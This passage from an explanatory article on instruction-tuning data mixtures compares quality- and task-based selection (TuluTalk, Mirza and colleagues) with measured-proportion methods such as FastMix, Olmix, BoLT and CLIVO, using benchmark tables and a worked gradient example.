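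This rule reduced the share of information seeking to 12%, although it looks neutral between tasks. The shares of advice, creative writing and reasoning also fell. The researchers then relaxed the thresholds slightly to restore about 3,000 examples from the depleted categories. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | IF-Eval | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
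| Tulu 3 sample (100,000) | 65.88 | 50.61 | 66.03 | 48.07 |
| SmolTalk sample (100,000) | 67.70 | 52.44 | 65.66 | 48.88 |
| Selected by quality (80,000) | 66.64 | 48.76 | 64.38 | 48.33 |
| Selected by quality and task (83,000) | 69.45 | 51.22 | 63.94 | 48.55 |

The extra examples coincided with gains of 2.8 points on GSM8K, or about 37 questions, and 2.5 points on HumanEval, or four of 164 problems. The GSM8K gain is still within the 3.6-point margin of error for two separate samples. The IF-Eval score fell slightly, even though the researchers had added the examples mainly to restore instruction following. It rose by 3.3 points in SmolLM2 1.7B, a much smaller base model.

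Selection also did not beat random sampling in this trial. The ordinary SmolTalk sample still had the highest average for Llama. A set of 3,000 extra examples chosen at random would have helped show whether the balance between tasks mattered.

The same rules worked somewhat better on the full datasets. The final TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu 3's mixture. Llama tuned on TuluTalk averaged 51.62, compared with 50.32 on Tulu 3 and 51.38 on SmolTalk, though Tulu 3 still scored higher on HumanEval (58.54 to 56.49). Matching both sources with less data is useful, but the lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points.

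Mirza and colleagues got a clearer benefit from a more elaborate method. Their pool of 707,000 examples includes FLAN V2, GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct, along with newer data. They sorted the examples into seven kinds of task and set a quota for each. They scored the responses differently for each kind, for example by checking every step of a mathematical solution or having a model review the code. To measure difficulty, they trained a model to predict how likely an average language model is to fail on an instruction.

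Each example's overall score is its difficulty multiplied by its quality, so an example needs a reasonable amount of both to score well. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers grouped similar examples within each task and took the best from each group. Across five base models and 13 benchmarks, tuning on 100,000 examples selected this way gave a higher average score than tuning on the whole pool. With Mistral 7B, 50,000 examples were enough.

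The quotas may not explain much of the improvement. In another experiment, Mirza and colleagues created an unbalanced pool in which two of the seven kinds of task made up nearly everything. Their method selected a balanced set of 25,000 examples, but the resulting model did no better than one trained on a random selection. If balance were valuable in itself, it should have helped most here. However, the rare tasks made up only about 4% of the pool, so the method probably had to accept weak examples to fill their quotas. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single unbalanced pool.

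### Proportions set by measurement

Most of the mixtures so far rest on judgement and repeated trials, but more recent methods try to calculate the proportions. They usually train many small proxy models, which stand in for the large one, on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best mixture. RegMix, for example, uses 512 proxy models in its standard setup for pretraining data.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, need only one. They noticed that drawing a share $\alpha_i$ of the examples from source $i$ has the same effect, on average, as drawing equally from every source and multiplying each source's loss by $\alpha_i$:

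$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, L_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1$$

A share of the data is hard to adjust gradually during training, but a multiplier isn't. The method alternates between updating the model and updating the shares, using the loss on a separate validation set to decide which shares should grow. For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the effect of a share on the validation loss is

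$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla L_i$$

The gradients $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ and $\nabla L_i$ are the rates at which each loss changes with the model's parameters. If their dot product is positive, training on source $i$ also reduces the validation loss, so that source's share of the mixture should rise.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation set consists of maths problems, and two sources start with equal shares. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns assume that each share changes by 0.05 times the product.

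| Source | Gradient of its loss | Product with the validation gradient (2, 1) | New share | Rescaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Chat | (1, −3) | −1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

These updates could remove the chat data altogether if repeated often enough. Tan and colleagues add a small penalty for concentrating on a few sources, and they include the training loss in the target so that the proportions don't follow the validation set too closely.

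For instruction tuning, they searched for the best mixture for mathematics and also tested it on coding and science questions. It scored 65.4, 5.5 points above the next best method. The search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with more than 115 for RegMix and a similar method. But the formula predicts only one step ahead, so it could undervalue data whose benefits appear late in training.

Dong and colleagues found that ratios hardly matter, but they changed the amount of one kind of data while keeping the others fixed. When the total is fixed instead, a larger share for mathematics leaves fewer examples of everything else. Searching for the best ratio can then still be useful, because changing the ratio changes the amount of each kind of data, and the amounts do matter.

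Several other projects from 2026 treat proportions as something to measure:

- *Olmix* (2026) tests the design choices behind such methods and describes the one that the developers of the Olmo 3 models used. It covers language-model training in general, and defines shares in tokens instead of examples.
- *BoLT* (2026) turns the problem into a benchmark for search methods. A method must choose the shares of instruction-following, maths and code examples from Tulu 3 in each of two training stages.
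- *CLIVO* (2026) divides the data into about a hundred groups by meaning and learns a share for each. With 100,000 instructions, 1.25% of the pool, it kept 97.2% of the score from training on everything.

Source names don't show what a dataset contains, and *CLIVO*'s finer groups could avoid this problem. But several of the methods it builds on select data for models that process images as well as text, so its result may not apply to text alone.

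All these methods depend on the choice of target. A validation set of maths problems will favour maths data, just as using MMLU to weight FLAN V2's sources favoured academic tasks over dialogue. The proportions may also suit only the model used to find them, since Harada and colleagues found that the relations between datasets change from one base model to another. A developer who finds a mixture with a small proxy model would still need to compare it with a simple alternative, such as equal shares, on the model they intend to release.
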